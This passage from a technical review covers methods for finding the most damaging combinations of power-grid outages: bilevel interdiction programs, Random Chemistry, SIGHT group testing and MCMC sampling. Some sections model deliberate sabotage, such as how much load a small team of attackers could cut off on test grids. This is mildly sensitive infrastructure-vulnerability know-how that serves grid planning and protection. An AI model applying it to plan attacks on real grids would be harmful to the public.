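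### The attacker and the operator

The attacker moves first and removes at most k components. The operator then changes the dispatch, and disconnects customers only if nothing else keeps the grid within its limits. As a formula:

worst damage = max over x in X of [ min over y in Y(x) of load lost ]

- x is the attack, a list with a 1 for each component the attacker removes and a 0 for each of the others.
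- X contains every list with at most k ones, so x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≤ k.
- y is the operator's response: the output of each generator, the load cut at each bus, and the resulting flows and phase angles.
- Y(x) contains every response that satisfies the power flow equations and the limits once the attacked components are gone.

The town that draws 180 MW through three 100 MW lines loses no load after one outage. After two outages, the operator disconnects 80 MW and runs the last line at its limit, so the worst damage for k = 2 is 80 MW. The cascade simulation gave 180 MW for the same pair of outages because nobody cut any load in the three seconds before the last line tripped.

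The attacker may use fewer than k outages because an extra one can help the operator. *The N-k Problem in Power Grids* (Bienstock and Verma, 2009) constructs a small network in which removing one particular line defeats the operator but removing two lines never does.

### Turning two problems into one

Standard solvers can't handle a minimum inside a maximum. In the DC model, however, the operator's problem is a linear program, and every linear minimisation has a matching maximisation, called its dual, with the same best value. The town shows how this helps:

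1. Write the operator's problem for a fixed attack. If s is the load lost and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the flows on the lines, the operator minimises s, subject to s + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ ≥ 180 and fᵢ ≤ 100 × (1 − xᵢ) for each line.
2. Replace it with its dual, which has one variable for each constraint. The variable λ is the load lost per extra megawatt of demand, and μᵢ is the load saved per extra megawatt of capacity on line i. The dual maximises 180λ − 100 × [(1 − x₁)μ₁ + (1 − x₂)μ₂ + (1 − x₃)μ₃], subject to λ ≤ 1 and λ ≤ μᵢ, with no variable below zero.
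3. Merge the two problems. The attacker was already maximising over x, so one solver can now choose x, λ and the μᵢ together.
4. Remove the products xᵢμᵢ, which are not linear. Replace each with a new variable wᵢ, subject to wᵢ ≤ μᵢ and wᵢ ≤ M × xᵢ. M is a constant at least as large as any value μᵢ needs to take, which is 1 in this case.

The solver now maximises 180λ − 100(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃) + 100(w₁ + w₂ + w₃). With lines 1 and 2 out, λ, all the μᵢ, w₁ and w₂ equal 1, which gives 180 − 300 + 200 = 80 MW.

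This is a mixed-integer linear program, because each xᵢ must be 0 or 1 while the other variables can take fractional values. A solver begins by allowing fractions for the xᵢ too, which gives an upper limit on the damage. It then splits the problem into cases, such as line 1 in or out of service, and discards any case whose upper limit is below the damage from the worst attack found so far. When no remaining case could contain a more damaging attack, the solver has proved that this one is the worst possible.

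In a meshed grid, each line needs another equation, which ties its flow to the difference in phase angle between its ends and applies only while the line is in service. Switching these equations on and off takes more constants like M. Bienstock and Verma found in tests that large constants made the solvers numerically unstable, but they proved that their formulation needs none larger than the highest value of 1 ÷ (flow limit × √reactance) on any line, which does not grow with the size of the grid.

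### Larger grids and weaker guarantees

An early paper, *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2004), used a heuristic that looks for damaging attacks but does not guarantee finding the worst one. The heuristic calculates the operator's best response, values each component mainly by the power flowing through it, and picks the most valuable set that the attackers have the resources to hit. It then calculates the response to that attack, updates the values and picks a new set.

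The attack was limited by the number of attackers instead of a fixed number of failures, k. One person could disable an overhead line, along with any parallel lines on the same towers, while a substation took three people. On a 24-bus test grid with 2,850 MW of load, a team of six could cut off 1,373 MW. The hardest cases, including those on a 48-bus grid, took about 200 seconds to solve.

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009) report in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* that the exact method, a single mixed-integer program, took up to three minutes on the 48-bus grid. For a grid with a few thousand buses, the computer ran out of memory before it could build the program.

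They therefore split the problem again, with one program proposing an attack and another calculating the operator's response. The method uses each response to set an upper limit on the damage other attacks could do. For example, if an attack cuts off 500 MW and line 7 still carries 80 MW, the method assumes that adding line 7 to the attack would cut off at most another 80 MW. The first program uses all these limits to choose the next attack. On a model of a US regional grid with about 5,000 buses and 6,000 lines, this took about an hour on a personal computer.

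The assumption can fail. Salmeron and colleagues give the example of two lines between the same two buses, identical except that one has a limit of 100 MW and the other 10 MW. The stronger line alone can deliver 100 MW. Repairing the weaker line reduces the total to 20 MW, because power divides equally between the two lines and the weaker one reaches its limit at 10 MW.

In thousands of rounds, no attack tested did more damage than its calculated limit. But this is a weak test, because the method proposes the attacks with the highest limits. An attack whose limit was wrongly low would probably never be tested.

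### The smallest attack that works

Bienstock and Verma instead looked for the smallest set of lines whose loss pushes the share of demand served below a chosen level. In their model, the operator can also switch generators off, which matters because many generators can't run below a minimum output. If an attack leaves a generator with nowhere to send that minimum, an operator who has to keep it running has no valid response.

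Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the smallest attack that satisfies every constraint collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. Search for a choice of generators and a dispatch that still serve enough demand.
3. If one exists, add a constraint that rules out this attack and, where possible, others that the same response would defeat. Return to step 1.
4. If none exists, stop. The attack succeeds, and no smaller one does.

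On a test grid with 118 buses, 186 lines and 17 generators, it produced these results:

| Share of demand still served | Lines the attacker must remove | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 92% | At most 2 | 18 seconds |
| Below 90% | 3 | 3 minutes |
| Below 88% | 3 | 10 minutes |
| Below 84% | 4 | 1.8 hours |
| Below 80% | More than 4 | 2.2 hours |

The proof in the last row covers all 48 million sets of four lines, which would take about 18 months to simulate at one second each. But on an artificial network with 98 nodes and 204 lines, one search for a set of four took 79 hours. These times come from 2009 software and computers, so they do not show today's limit.

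Bienstock and Verma also describe a faster approximation by Pinar, Meza, Donde and Lesieutre, which divides the grid into two parts. The load served can't exceed the demand in the first part, plus the generating capacity in the second, plus the capacity of the surviving lines between them. In the three-line town example, the town is the second part and has no generators. If nobody outside the town draws power, losing two lines limits the load served to 0 + 0 + 100 MW. The attacker looks for the fewest lines whose loss brings this limit below the chosen level. Any attack found this way will work, but it may include more lines than necessary, because the actual flows may not be able to use all the capacity counted in the limit.

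### Assuming a perfect operator

Unlike a list of simulated cases, an exact solution guarantees a limit on the worst damage. If the worst damage for k = 3 is 500 MW, an operator who responds perfectly never has to cut off more than 500 MW after losing any three components. The guarantee holds only for the model, demand and set of components that the solver used.

Real operators can be slower or less well informed than the model assumes, and this can change which set of outages is the worst. Suppose one pair of outages overloads a line so badly that a cascade would cut off 2,000 MW within seconds, but an immediate redispatch would prevent any loss. Another pair isolates a village that uses 50 MW. The optimiser scores the first pair at zero and reports the second as the worst.

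Salmeron and colleagues deliberately leave out cascades. They argue that operators can restore most of the load lost in a cascade within hours or days, whereas replacing a destroyed transformer can take weeks or months. This is reasonable for deciding which substations to protect from sabotage. But for an operator who wants to know whether the next two line trips will black out a region, cascades are the main danger, and the optimiser's answer doesn't account for them.

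### Weighing damage by probability

A fixed k treats every set of that size as equally likely. Another option is to maximise the load lost times the probability of the outages. If component i fails independently with probability pᵢ, taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

score = ln(load lost) + x₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) + … + x_N × ln(p_N ÷ (1 − p_N))

The probability terms are linear in x, so they fit into a mixed-integer program. The logarithm of the load lost is nonlinear, but a solver can approximate it with straight line segments. The attacker no longer needs a fixed k, because each unlikely outage lowers the score.

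When every line has a 5% chance of failing, each extra outage divides the probability of the set by 19. A triple therefore ranks above a pair only if it cuts off more than 19 times as much load. If the pair cuts off 200 MW, the triple must cut off more than 3,800 MW.

Dawson and Fan balance severity and probability differently, adding the logarithm of the prior probability to the severity itself. If each line has a 5% chance of failing, an extra outage lowers the total by ln 19, or about 2.9 points of severity. If one point stood for 1 MW, an extra outage would have to add about 3 MW of damage to make up for this. If a point stood for 100 MW, it would have to add almost 300 MW. Their severity score adds generation costs to heavily weighted penalties for breaking limits, so the size of the penalties affects which combinations rank highest.

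The sum in the first formula is also valid only if the outages are independent. A modeller can treat two lines on the same towers as one component with its own probability, much as Salmeron and colleagues did for attacks. Region-wide causes, such as storms, are harder to include.

### Gradient methods for the AC model

The duality method doesn't carry over to the nonlinear AC equations. Donti, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, instead follow slopes. They allow partial outages, so each component has an outage level between 0 and 1, and the levels may add up to at most k. A line at level 0.3 has lost 30% of its ability to carry current. The search then alternates between attacker and dispatcher:

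1. Choose a dispatch that is cheap when nothing has failed.
2. Solve the AC equations for the current outage levels, allowing the operator small adjustments. Calculate a loss from the generation cost and the amount by which power fails to balance at each bus.
3. Work out how the loss would change with each outage level, and move the levels in the direction that raises it.
4. Bring the levels back within the budget. With k = 2, for example, levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 2.3, so each falls by 0.1.
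5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to ten times. Then adjust the dispatch to reduce the loss under this attack and return to step 2.

Step 3 would be slow if it needed a new power flow for each of several thousand components. Donti and colleagues avoid this with implicit differentiation. If the outage levels y and the operator's response z satisfy a set of equations g(y, z) = 0, then

change in z per unit of y = −(∂g/∂z)⁻¹ × ∂g/∂y

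Suppose there is only one equation, and raising y by one unit raises g by 2, while raising z by one unit lowers g by 4. Then z must rise by 0.5 for each unit rise in y to keep g at zero. On a full grid, ∂g/∂z is a large matrix, but the solver has already factorised it in step 2 and can reuse the result. Each round takes about the same time for any k.

Donti and colleagues ran the method with k = 3 on a 4,622-bus grid with 6,133 possible outages, which form more than 38 billion triples. The run took 21 minutes on a laptop. They then tested the resulting dispatch on a sample of contingencies and compared it with two others, one chosen only for cost and one computed with a program called PowerModels to withstand single outages.

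| | Single outages | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingencies tested | 6,133 | 359,712 | 428,730 |
| Violations, cost-only dispatch | 59 | 10,572 | 4,086 |
| Violations, PowerModels | 37 | 4,005 | 5,391 |
| Violations, Donti and colleagues | 36 | 3,580 | 1,122 |

Their dispatch had far fewer violations for triples than either alternative, but it was not secure. It still broke limits after 36 single outages, and 191 of its 1,122 triple violations did not occur under the cost-only dispatch. The test covered only about one triple in 90,000.

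The counts for triples also look too low. In a uniform random sample, about 7,500 of the triples would contain one of those 36 single outages, and further outages would rarely undo the violation. The triples may not have been sampled uniformly, or the counts may be defined differently in different columns. Comparing dispatches within a column is more reliable.

Partial outages also mean that the worst attack may not correspond to any real contingency. On a 14-bus grid with k = 2, the attack that Donti and colleagues found was spread over several partly impaired lines. In Bienstock and Verma's continuous version of the problem, which still uses DC flows, the attacker raises the resistance of lines within a budget. On a 49-node network, one attack overloaded a line by 20%. But completely removing the three hardest-hit lines left every line within its limit, and the exact method confirmed that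 removing any three lines would not cause an overload.

When the lines had less capacity, the two methods agreed more closely. In three of the six cases compared, the three hardest-hit lines were exactly those the mixed-integer method chose. The continuous version also handled a larger network, with 1,368 lines, although the runs took 10 hours or more.

Zhai and colleagues include the cascade itself in a calculation of this kind. The search needs a slope to follow, and a relay's sudden trip doesn't provide one, so they replace the trip with a smooth curve. They then solve equations that the worst initial disturbance must satisfy. Because lesser disturbances can also satisfy these equations, Zhai and colleagues recommend running the calculation many times and comparing the results. In their tests on a 24-bus grid, they disturbed one branch at a time, so they did not try the method on combinations.

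### Stopping at the wrong peak

Following the slope upwards leads to a peak, but not necessarily the highest one. Dawson and Fan illustrate this with a curve that has two valleys. Turned upside down, it can stand for the damage from an attack with a single setting x:

damage = x² + 0.5x³ − x⁴

The curve has a peak of 0.13 at x = −0.54 and a higher one of 0.52 at x = 0.92, with a valley at zero between them. If the attacker starts at x = −0.2, where the slope is −0.31, it moves left to increase the damage, away from the higher peak. It stops at −0.54 because any small change from there reduces the damage, even though it has reached only a quarter of the possible damage.

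The same can happen on a grid. Suppose two towns each depend on two lines, and the first town loses 100 MW if both its lines fail, while the second loses 300 MW. An attacker with k = 2 who has removed both of the first town's lines gains nothing by shifting a little of the budget to the second town's. The second town's lines still deliver enough power when slightly impaired, while the first town gets some of its supply back. The attacker therefore stops at a loss of 100 MW, and the dispatcher then protects the first town. Dawson and Fan found in tests of this approach that the final dispatch can look much safer than it is.

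Starting from several points helps, but it does not rule out a higher peak. In one of Bienstock and Verma's tests, four starting points gave maximum line loadings between 2.13 and 2.18 times the limit, and the same six lines were the hardest hit each time. This is reassuring for that network, though all four runs could have missed the same higher peak.

### Finding more than one dangerous set

Other sets of failures may be almost as damaging as the worst one. In the 24-bus example of Salmeron and colleagues, a different plan for the same six attackers cut off 1,258 MW, only 8% less than the most damaging plan they found. A planner who protected only the components in the most damaging plan could leave the grid almost as vulnerable as before.

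An exact solver can keep finding combinations after the first. If the worst pair is lines 1 and 2, adding the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 rules out that pair and every larger set that contains it, and the next run finds the worst of the rest. Each answer takes a full run, so listing the 336 failing pairs on the Polish model would take 337 runs, including a final one to prove that none remain. At an hour per run, this would take about two weeks, and there are usually many more dangerous sets of three or more.

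## Shrinking a large failing set to a minimal one

Exact optimisation is too slow to list the tens of thousands of dangerous sets that a large grid can have. Eppstein and Hines found the 336 failing pairs on the Polish model with a method called Random Chemistry. It starts with a large set of outages that blacks out the grid and discards outages until only the essential ones remain.

Large failing sets are easy to find because one simulation with 80 outages covers 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. On the Polish model, 80 random branches contain on average about 0.8 minimal failing sets of two or three branches, plus some larger ones, so a few random draws are usually enough to find a set that fails. The method's name, Random Chemistry, comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who proposed a similar procedure for finding small groups of molecules that catalyse each other's formation.

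### The three steps

1. Draw 80 random branches and simulate losing them all at once. If the grid survives, draw again. After 20 unsuccessful draws, double the number of branches.
2. Draw a random subset of the failing set and simulate that. If it still causes system failure, keep it and discard the rest. If not, try another subset of the same size. The sizes are 40, 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5. If 20 subsets of one size all prove harmless, abandon the run.
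3. Remove outages one at a time from the last five. If the grid still fails without an outage, discard that outage, and otherwise put it back. Stop when every remaining outage is necessary.

The sizes halve at first and then shrink by about a third, because when few branches are left, removing a smaller share of them is less likely to break up a failing set.

Suppose a draw of 80 lines contains only one minimal failing set, the pair A and B. A random half of the 80 includes both lines about a quarter of the time, so the first reduction takes about four tries.

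| Reduction | Chance that a random subset keeps both lines | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 | 25% | 4.1 |
| 40 to 20 | 24% | 4.1 |
| 20 to 14 | 48% | 2.1 |
| 14 to 10 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 10 to 7 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 7 to 5 | 48% | 2.1 |

After about 17 simulations, the set is down to outages A, B, C, D and E. The grid still fails when C is left out of the set, so C is dropped, but it survives when A is left out, so A is kept. Testing D, B and E in turn the same way removes D and E and keeps B, which leaves A and B. No single outage causes system failure on this grid, so the pair is minimal.

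A random half of the branches is less likely to contain every member of a larger failing set. If the 80 branches contain a failing set of five and no smaller one, a random half includes all five only 2.7% of the time. More than half of such runs end at the first reduction because all 20 halves tried are harmless.

The number of simulations in a run grows with the logarithm of the number of branches, because each halving takes about four simulations for a pair, whether the set has 80 branches or 8,000. If a grid were twice as large and the search started from 160 branches instead of 80, a run would need about four more simulations, while the number of pairs would quadruple. Total computing time can grow faster than the logarithm, because a larger grid may need more runs and each simulation takes longer. Clarfeld and colleagues measured an average of 2.35 seconds per run on the Polish model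 and 9.5 seconds on their western US network, where they started from 320 branches.

### Results on the Polish grid

In a sample of 1,000 successful runs, Eppstein and Hines averaged 48 simulations per run and 1.57 runs per success, or about 75 simulations for each minimal failing set. Half of the successful runs ended in a pair, so finding a pair took about 151 simulations on average. The table shows these averages and the results of all 735,500 successful runs.

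| Size of set | Share of successful runs | Different sets found | Simulations per find | Simulations per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 336 | 151 | 12,476 |
| 3 | 30% | 25,059 | 251 | about 150,000 |
| 4 | 16% | 95,677 | 471 | unknown |
| 5 | 4% | 27,171 | 1,884 | unknown |

Random search simulates random pairs or triples until one fails. It needs about 85 times as many simulations as Random Chemistry to find each failing pair, and about 600 times as many to find each failing triple.

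The advantage is smaller for anyone who wants a complete list of pairs, because Random Chemistry keeps finding the same ones. The 735,500 successful runs took about 55 million simulations, while testing every pair takes only 4.2 million. The last new pair turned up within the first 35,500 successes, but reaching that point could still have taken up to 2.7 million simulations. The method saves much more on triples. Testing every triple would take about 4 billion simulations, more than 70 times as many as Eppstein and Hines used for all four sizes together.

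The collections of larger sets are far from complete, since most of the sets of four and five found near the end of the search were still new. The table lists fewer sets of five than of four, but the grid may not have fewer. Runs that start from larger failing sets succeed less often, and a starting set that also contains a failing pair will often shrink to that pair instead.

### A few branches in many failing sets

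One branch appeared in 112 of the 336 failing pairs, and 2,704 of the 2,896 branches appeared in none. The counts roughly follow a power law, in which a few branches have very high counts and most have low ones. A planner could therefore remove a third of the failing pairs by making that one branch reliable enough that it practically never fails.

Larger failing sets involve many more branches in total. At least 1,812 branches appeared in a failing triple and 2,487 in a failing set of four. No branch appeared in more than 17% of the triples found or 6% of the sets of four, so fixing one branch would remove a smaller share of these sets.

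The branches that appear most often in failing pairs also tend to appear most often in failing triples. Clarfeld and colleagues found that eight of the ten most common branches in the Polish model's failing pairs were also among the ten most common in its failing triples. On the western US network, nine of the ten were the same. A planner can therefore use a search for pairs to decide which branches to focus on in a search for triples, although this misses triples made up of other branches.

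### How many sets remain undiscovered

Repeated finds give an estimate of how many sets the search has missed. Suppose somebody draws numbered balls from a jar, putting each one back, and has seen 300 different numbers. If one draw in ten still produces a new number, the 300 known balls must make up about 90% of the jar, so it holds about 333. Eppstein and Hines used the same reasoning:

estimated total = different sets found ÷ (1 − share of recent finds that are new)

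The researchers estimated that there were 338 pairs, two more than they had found, and about 26,900 triples, of which they had found 93%. They had too few repeats to make a reasonable estimate for sets of four or five.

The formula wrongly assumes that every set is equally easy to find. Clarfeld and colleagues, including both Eppstein and Hines, withdrew the argument after finding that some sets turn up far more often than others. Unequal chances make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 200 failing sets, and a run is ten times as likely to find any one of the first 100 as any one of the other 100. When the search has found all of the first 100 and 30 of the others, the next find has only a 6.4% chance of being new. The formula then estimates a total of 139, although 70 sets remain undiscovered.

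Random Chemistry especially under-samples failing sets that contain the most common branches. In the western US network, one branch is in 30.3% of the failing pairs, but Clarfeld and Eppstein found it in only 20.4% of the pairs the search returned. They traced most of the difference to the random starting sets. A likely reason is that a starting set with this branch often contains more than one branch that forms a failing pair with it, but each run returns only one pair. A starting set of 96 branches that includes this branch contains about 1.3 such partners on average. The method therefore doesn't produce the unbiased collections that Eppstein and Hines intended, and it understates how much a few branches dominate the failing sets.

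Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, allowed for unequal chances of finding each set by fitting a more flexible curve to the number of different sets found as the search went on. Testing every pair in a modified version of the Polish model showed that 540 pairs fail, and the estimates from three separate searches all converged on that number. For triples, the curve levelled off at about 64,000, of which the search had found 38,212. Nobody has checked the 64,000 estimate by exhaustive search.

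On the western US network, the search found so few repeated triples that no curve would fit reliably. Clarfeld and colleagues instead calculated a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit comes from a formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures:

lower limit = different sets found + (sets found once)² ÷ (2 × sets found twice)

If a search has found 1,000 triples, 400 of them once and 200 twice, the lower limit is 1,000 + 400² ÷ (2 × 200), or 1,400.

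For the upper limit, Clarfeld and colleagues took the pair of branches that appeared in more failing triples than any other and tested every triple containing it, which takes only about 12,700 simulations. Suppose the search had already found 20% of the failing triples with that pair. Because the search under-samples common pairs, it has probably found more than 20% of all failing triples, so the total should be less than five times the number found. Together, the two methods give an estimate of 200,000 to 290,000 failing triples in the network. The upper limit is less certain because it depends on this under-sampling, which they observed in the 20 most common pairs but did not prove.

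### Group testing

Random Chemistry is a form of group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed during the Second World War as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis. In his scheme, a laboratory mixes blood from many soldiers and tests the mixture once. A negative result clears the whole group, so further tests are needed only if the result is positive.

A grid is harder to test because the fault lies in a combination of branches rather than a single one. Mathematicians describe such problems with a hypergraph, a network whose links can each join any number of points. Here the points are branches, and each link joins a set of branches that might fail together. The goal is to find the "defective" links, which are the minimal failing sets.

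For pairs, this theory offers a strong guarantee. If exactly d of m possible pairs are defective, a method by Johann finds all of them in at most

d × (log₂(m ÷ d), rounded up, + 7) tests

For the Polish model's 336 failing pairs, Johann's limit would be 336 × (14 + 7), or 7,056 tests, instead of 4.2 million. But the limit is guaranteed only when the tester knows d in advance and a group fails if and only if it contains a defective pair. On a grid, a group can also fail because it contains a minimal failing set of three or more, which the limit doesn't account for.

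Clarfeld and Eppstein adapted the approach into an algorithm called SIGHT, which looks for one minimal failing set at a time. It lists the branches of a failing group in random order and finds the shortest run from the start of the list that still makes the grid fail. The last branch in that run must be essential, because the grid survives losing only the branches before it. SIGHT keeps this branch and repeats the search on the earlier ones.

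Suppose there are eight branches, and the third and sixth form a failing pair. The search goes as follows:

1. Test all eight. They cause a failure.
2. Test the first four (harmless), the first six (failure) and the first five (harmless). The sixth branch is therefore essential.
3. Test the sixth branch with the first three (failure), then with the first two (harmless). The third branch is therefore essential too.
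4. Test the third and sixth alone. They cause a failure, so the search has found its pair.

This takes seven tests, whereas testing every possible pair would take 28. Starting from 96 branches and looking for failing sets of up to four, a single run takes at most 40 tests with SIGHT and at most 146 with Random Chemistry. Either run may find nothing.

Clarfeld and Eppstein compared the two methods on the western US network, running each 500,000 times from the same random starting sets of 96 branches.

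| | SIGHT | Random Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal failing sets returned | 10,798 | 10,883 |
| Median simulations per set found | 56 | 68 |
| Median simulations that ended in failure, per set found | 10 | 8 |
| Median time per set found | 148.5 seconds | 133.8 seconds |

SIGHT needed fewer simulations than Random Chemistry but took longer, because more of its simulations ended in a blackout. For sets of 96 branches, simulating a failing set took about 27 times as long as simulating a harmless one, since the program had to follow the cascade. The two methods' results also had almost the same bias.

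The best size for the starting set also depends on how long failing tests take. Eppstein and Hines had recommended starting with enough branches to cause a failure within a few tries, so Clarfeld and colleagues used 320 on this network. Clarfeld and Eppstein found that 96 was faster, even though 97.2% of the starting sets were then harmless. This is because a harmless starting set takes only one quick simulation, while a large failing one leads to several slow ones. The change made Random Chemistry 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast, depending on the largest set size it searched for.

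In other systems, a failing test may finish sooner than a passing one. For example, a drone simulation that stops at the first collision would take less time when the team fails, which would favour SIGHT.

### When an extra outage prevents a failure

Both methods rely on larger sets usually failing if they contain a minimal failing set, but there are exceptions. Suppose losing lines A and B overloads line C and starts a cascade, but all the power that reaches C comes through line D. If D is out too, C carries nothing and the cascade never starts. Testing A, B and D together would therefore miss the dangerous pair.

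Rezaei and colleagues tested how much an extra outage changes the size of a blackout by adding every possible third branch to each of the 540 failing pairs, about 1.56 million triples in all. In the middle 80% of cases, the blackout was between 1.9% smaller and 0.9% larger than with the pair alone. The assumption therefore holds well for one extra outage, although the remaining 20% could include cases in which the third outage prevented most of the damage.

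The problem is more common when there are many extra outages. In tests of SIGHT, 9.7% of the pairs it found first turned up inside a failing triple because an earlier test had wrongly cleared a group. Similarly, 22.5% of the triples first turned up inside failing sets of four. In these cases, SIGHT also has to test the smaller subsets.

Random Chemistry works better during the reductions because it draws a new random subset after each harmless one. But its last step, which removes outages one at a time, can wrongly report a set as minimal. For example, four outages might cause a failure that doesn't occur if any one of them is removed, even though two of the four would cause a failure on their own. The original procedure would report all four as minimal. Later versions avoid this error by testing all pairs among the last five outages, then all triples, and so on, which takes at most 25 simulations.

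### Timing, load and the simulator

In all of these searches, the outages happen at the same moment. Eppstein and Hines acknowledge that order and timing can matter, but they didn't test either. Suppose losing line A raises the load on line C to 110 MW, above its limit of 100 MW, and losing line B lowers it by 20 MW. If A and B fail together, C carries 90 MW and stays in service. If B fails a minute after A, C has already tripped, because the simulator's relays allow a 10% overload for only 25 seconds. The grid has then lost three lines instead of two, and these searches never test that case.

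The list of failing sets also depends on how researchers set up the grid model. The number of failing pairs in the Polish model rose from 336 to 540 after Rezaei and colleagues changed the flow limits, the dispatch and the definition of system failure. Rezaei, Eppstein and Hines repeated the search at different levels of demand in a second paper on that version of the grid, *Rapid Assessment, Visualization and Mitigation of Cascading Failure Risk in Power Systems*.

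| Demand, as a share of the winter peak | Failing pairs |
|---|---|
| 75% | 39 |
| 85% | 345 |
| 100% | 540 |
| 115% | 378 |

The number fell at the highest demand because the dispatch used more local generation, which left less power on the long-distance lines. The counts for individual branches changed even more. Branch 96 was in 6 failing pairs at 90% demand, 191 at 105% and 40 at 115%, so a planner who studied only one demand level could easily misjudge its importance.

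Small changes in demand matter less. When demand rose by 1%, on average 89% of the failing pairs remained dangerous, so an operator could recheck the known pairs first. Changing the dispatch can also remove many failing pairs. At 100% demand, Rezaei and colleagues calculated a new dispatch that kept three critical branches below half of their normal limits, which reduced the failing pairs from 540 to 320 and raised generation costs by less than 2%.

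Random Chemistry can use any simulator that reports whether a set of outages causes a failure. But all the grid results above come from DC simulators, so the searches could not have found sets that are dangerous only because of voltage collapse, instability or hidden failures. If a more detailed simulator took ten minutes per run, the 75 runs per failing set would take more than 12 hours on one processor.

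An AC simulator would also have trouble with the early steps, because its solver may find no solution with 80 branches out at once. If the search treats every such case as a system failure, it may end with a set of outages that makes the solver fail but doesn't cause a real blackout. Anyone using the method this way would need to check the final pair or triple separately.

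## Sampling combinations that are both likely and severe

Random Chemistry ignores how likely each outage is, so it treats two ageing lines in a storm zone the same as two lines that almost never fail. Dawson and Fan's search moves randomly through the possible combinations but takes into account their probability and severity, so it should spend most of its time on those that are both likely and severe.

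### Combining probability and severity

For a given dispatch, Dawson and Fan give every combination of line failures a weight:

weight = prior probability × e^severity

The sampler should return each combination in proportion to its weight, whose logarithm is the sum of severity and log probability described earlier. One more point of severity therefore makes a combination e (about 2.7) times as likely to come up.

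The severity score includes a penalty of 100 points for each unit by which the grid breaks a limit. The limits cover generator output, supply to loads and bus voltages, but not line flows. An overloaded line therefore adds nothing to the score unless it also pushes a voltage or a generator's output past its limit.

Lines in this model can fail partly. Each line has a strength, which can be any number, and the strength sets its admittance, a measure of how easily current flows through it:

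admittance = normal admittance ÷ (1 + e^(−strength))

A line with a large positive strength works normally, one with a strength of zero has half its normal admittance, and one with a large negative strength is almost completely out. The prior for each line's strength is a bell curve, placed so that the strength has a 5% chance of being below zero.

The 5% is therefore the chance that a line loses more than half its admittance. The chance that it loses nearly all of its admittance depends on the width of the curve. A line would lose at least 95% of its admittance in about two draws per million with a standard deviation of 1, and in 2.6% of draws with a standard deviation of 10. Real lines are nearly always either fully in service or fully out, and only the wider curve comes close to this.

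### One step of the sampler

The sampler is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a space by a sequence of random moves, each depending only on the current position. Dawson and Fan mainly use a version called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. With a step size τ, one step goes as follows:

1. Drift: move every line's strength in the direction that raises the logarithm of the weight, by τ times the slope.
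2. Noise: add a random number to each strength, drawn from a bell curve with variance 2τ.
3. Accept or reject: compare the new position with the old one and decide whether to move there.

The drift weakens lines whose impairment would raise the severity, while the prior pulls the other lines back towards normal. In the last part of the step, the algorithm calculates

ratio = (weight of new × chance of proposing old from new) ÷ (weight of old × chance of proposing new from old)

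It accepts the move if the ratio is at least one, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio. If it rejects the move, it keeps the current combination. Only relative weights matter, so nobody has to add up the weights of all possible combinations.

On the two-peaked curve from the section on optimisation, noise can carry the search towards the higher peak even when the slope leads away from it. Suppose the logarithm of the weight is x² + 0.5x³ − x⁴ and the search starts at x = −0.2, where the slope leads away from the higher peak. With τ = 0.1, the drift moves x left by 0.03, but the noise is typically about 0.45 in either direction. If the noise is +0.83, the proposal is x = 0.6, on the slope of the higher peak. The logarithm of the weight rises by 0.30, and correcting for the different chances of proposing this move and its reverse subtracts 0.24. The acceptance ratio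 is therefore above one, so the sampler accepts the move. Noise of +0.83 or more occurs in about 3% of steps.

The sampler can also go back. From the higher peak at 0.92, it would accept a proposed move to the bottom of the valley 59% of the time. Over many steps, it visits each region in proportion to its weight.

However, valleys can be much deeper on a grid because the penalties are large. If the curve were 100 times as high, the sampler would accept a move from the lower peak to the bottom of the valley only about three times in a million. Dawson and Fan therefore run several chains from different starting points. They also offer tempering, which multiplies the severity by a factor that rises gradually from near zero to one, so the valleys start out shallow. None of their test problems needed tempering to converge.

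The slopes come from automatic differentiation, in which the program works out how each calculation in the simulator responds to small changes in its inputs. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) measured the extra time this takes in *RADIUM*, a later version of the method. Computing slopes increased the time for a 14-bus simulation from 1.2 to 1.7 milliseconds, and for a 57-bus simulation from 10.7 to 13.6 milliseconds. If a simulator can't supply slopes, the sampler can leave out the drift, but it converged much more slowly without it on the grid problems.

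Dawson and Fan also prove an upper limit on the number of steps. The limit grows with the square of the number of unknowns, but it also contains the factor e^(40LR²), where L measures how fast the slope of the severity can change and R is the size of the region in which the weight may have several peaks. Even if LR² is 1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, which makes the limit too large to be practical. The proof also requires the slope to change smoothly, but on the grids it jumps wherever a penalty begins. For both reasons, the evidence for the sampler comes from the experiments.

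### Why the number of outages need not be fixed

The prior replaces a fixed k, as in the probability-weighted optimisation described earlier, because each further outage must add enough severity to make up for its low probability.

The real model is continuous, but the calculation is simpler to illustrate with lines that are either in or out. If each line has a 5% chance of being out, an extra outage changes the total by ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95), or −2.94 points. Each unit of violation adds 100 points, so an extra 0.03 units is enough to offset this. On the usual scale, where a normal voltage is 1, that is one bus voltage going further beyond its limit by 3% of normal voltage.

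Suppose losing line A alone breaks the limits by 0.02 units. The table compares how often the sampler would return A alone and A together with B.

| Violation with A and B out | More common result |
|---|---|
| 0.04 units | A alone, 2.6 times as often |
| 0.06 units | A and B, 2.9 times as often |
| 0.10 units | A and B, 157 times as often |

With a penalty of 10 instead of 100, the second outage would have to add 0.29 units of damage to offset its low prior probability. The user no longer chooses k but still influences it through the penalty. At 100, the prior constrains the search only weakly, so the search will add an unlikely outage for a small increase in damage.

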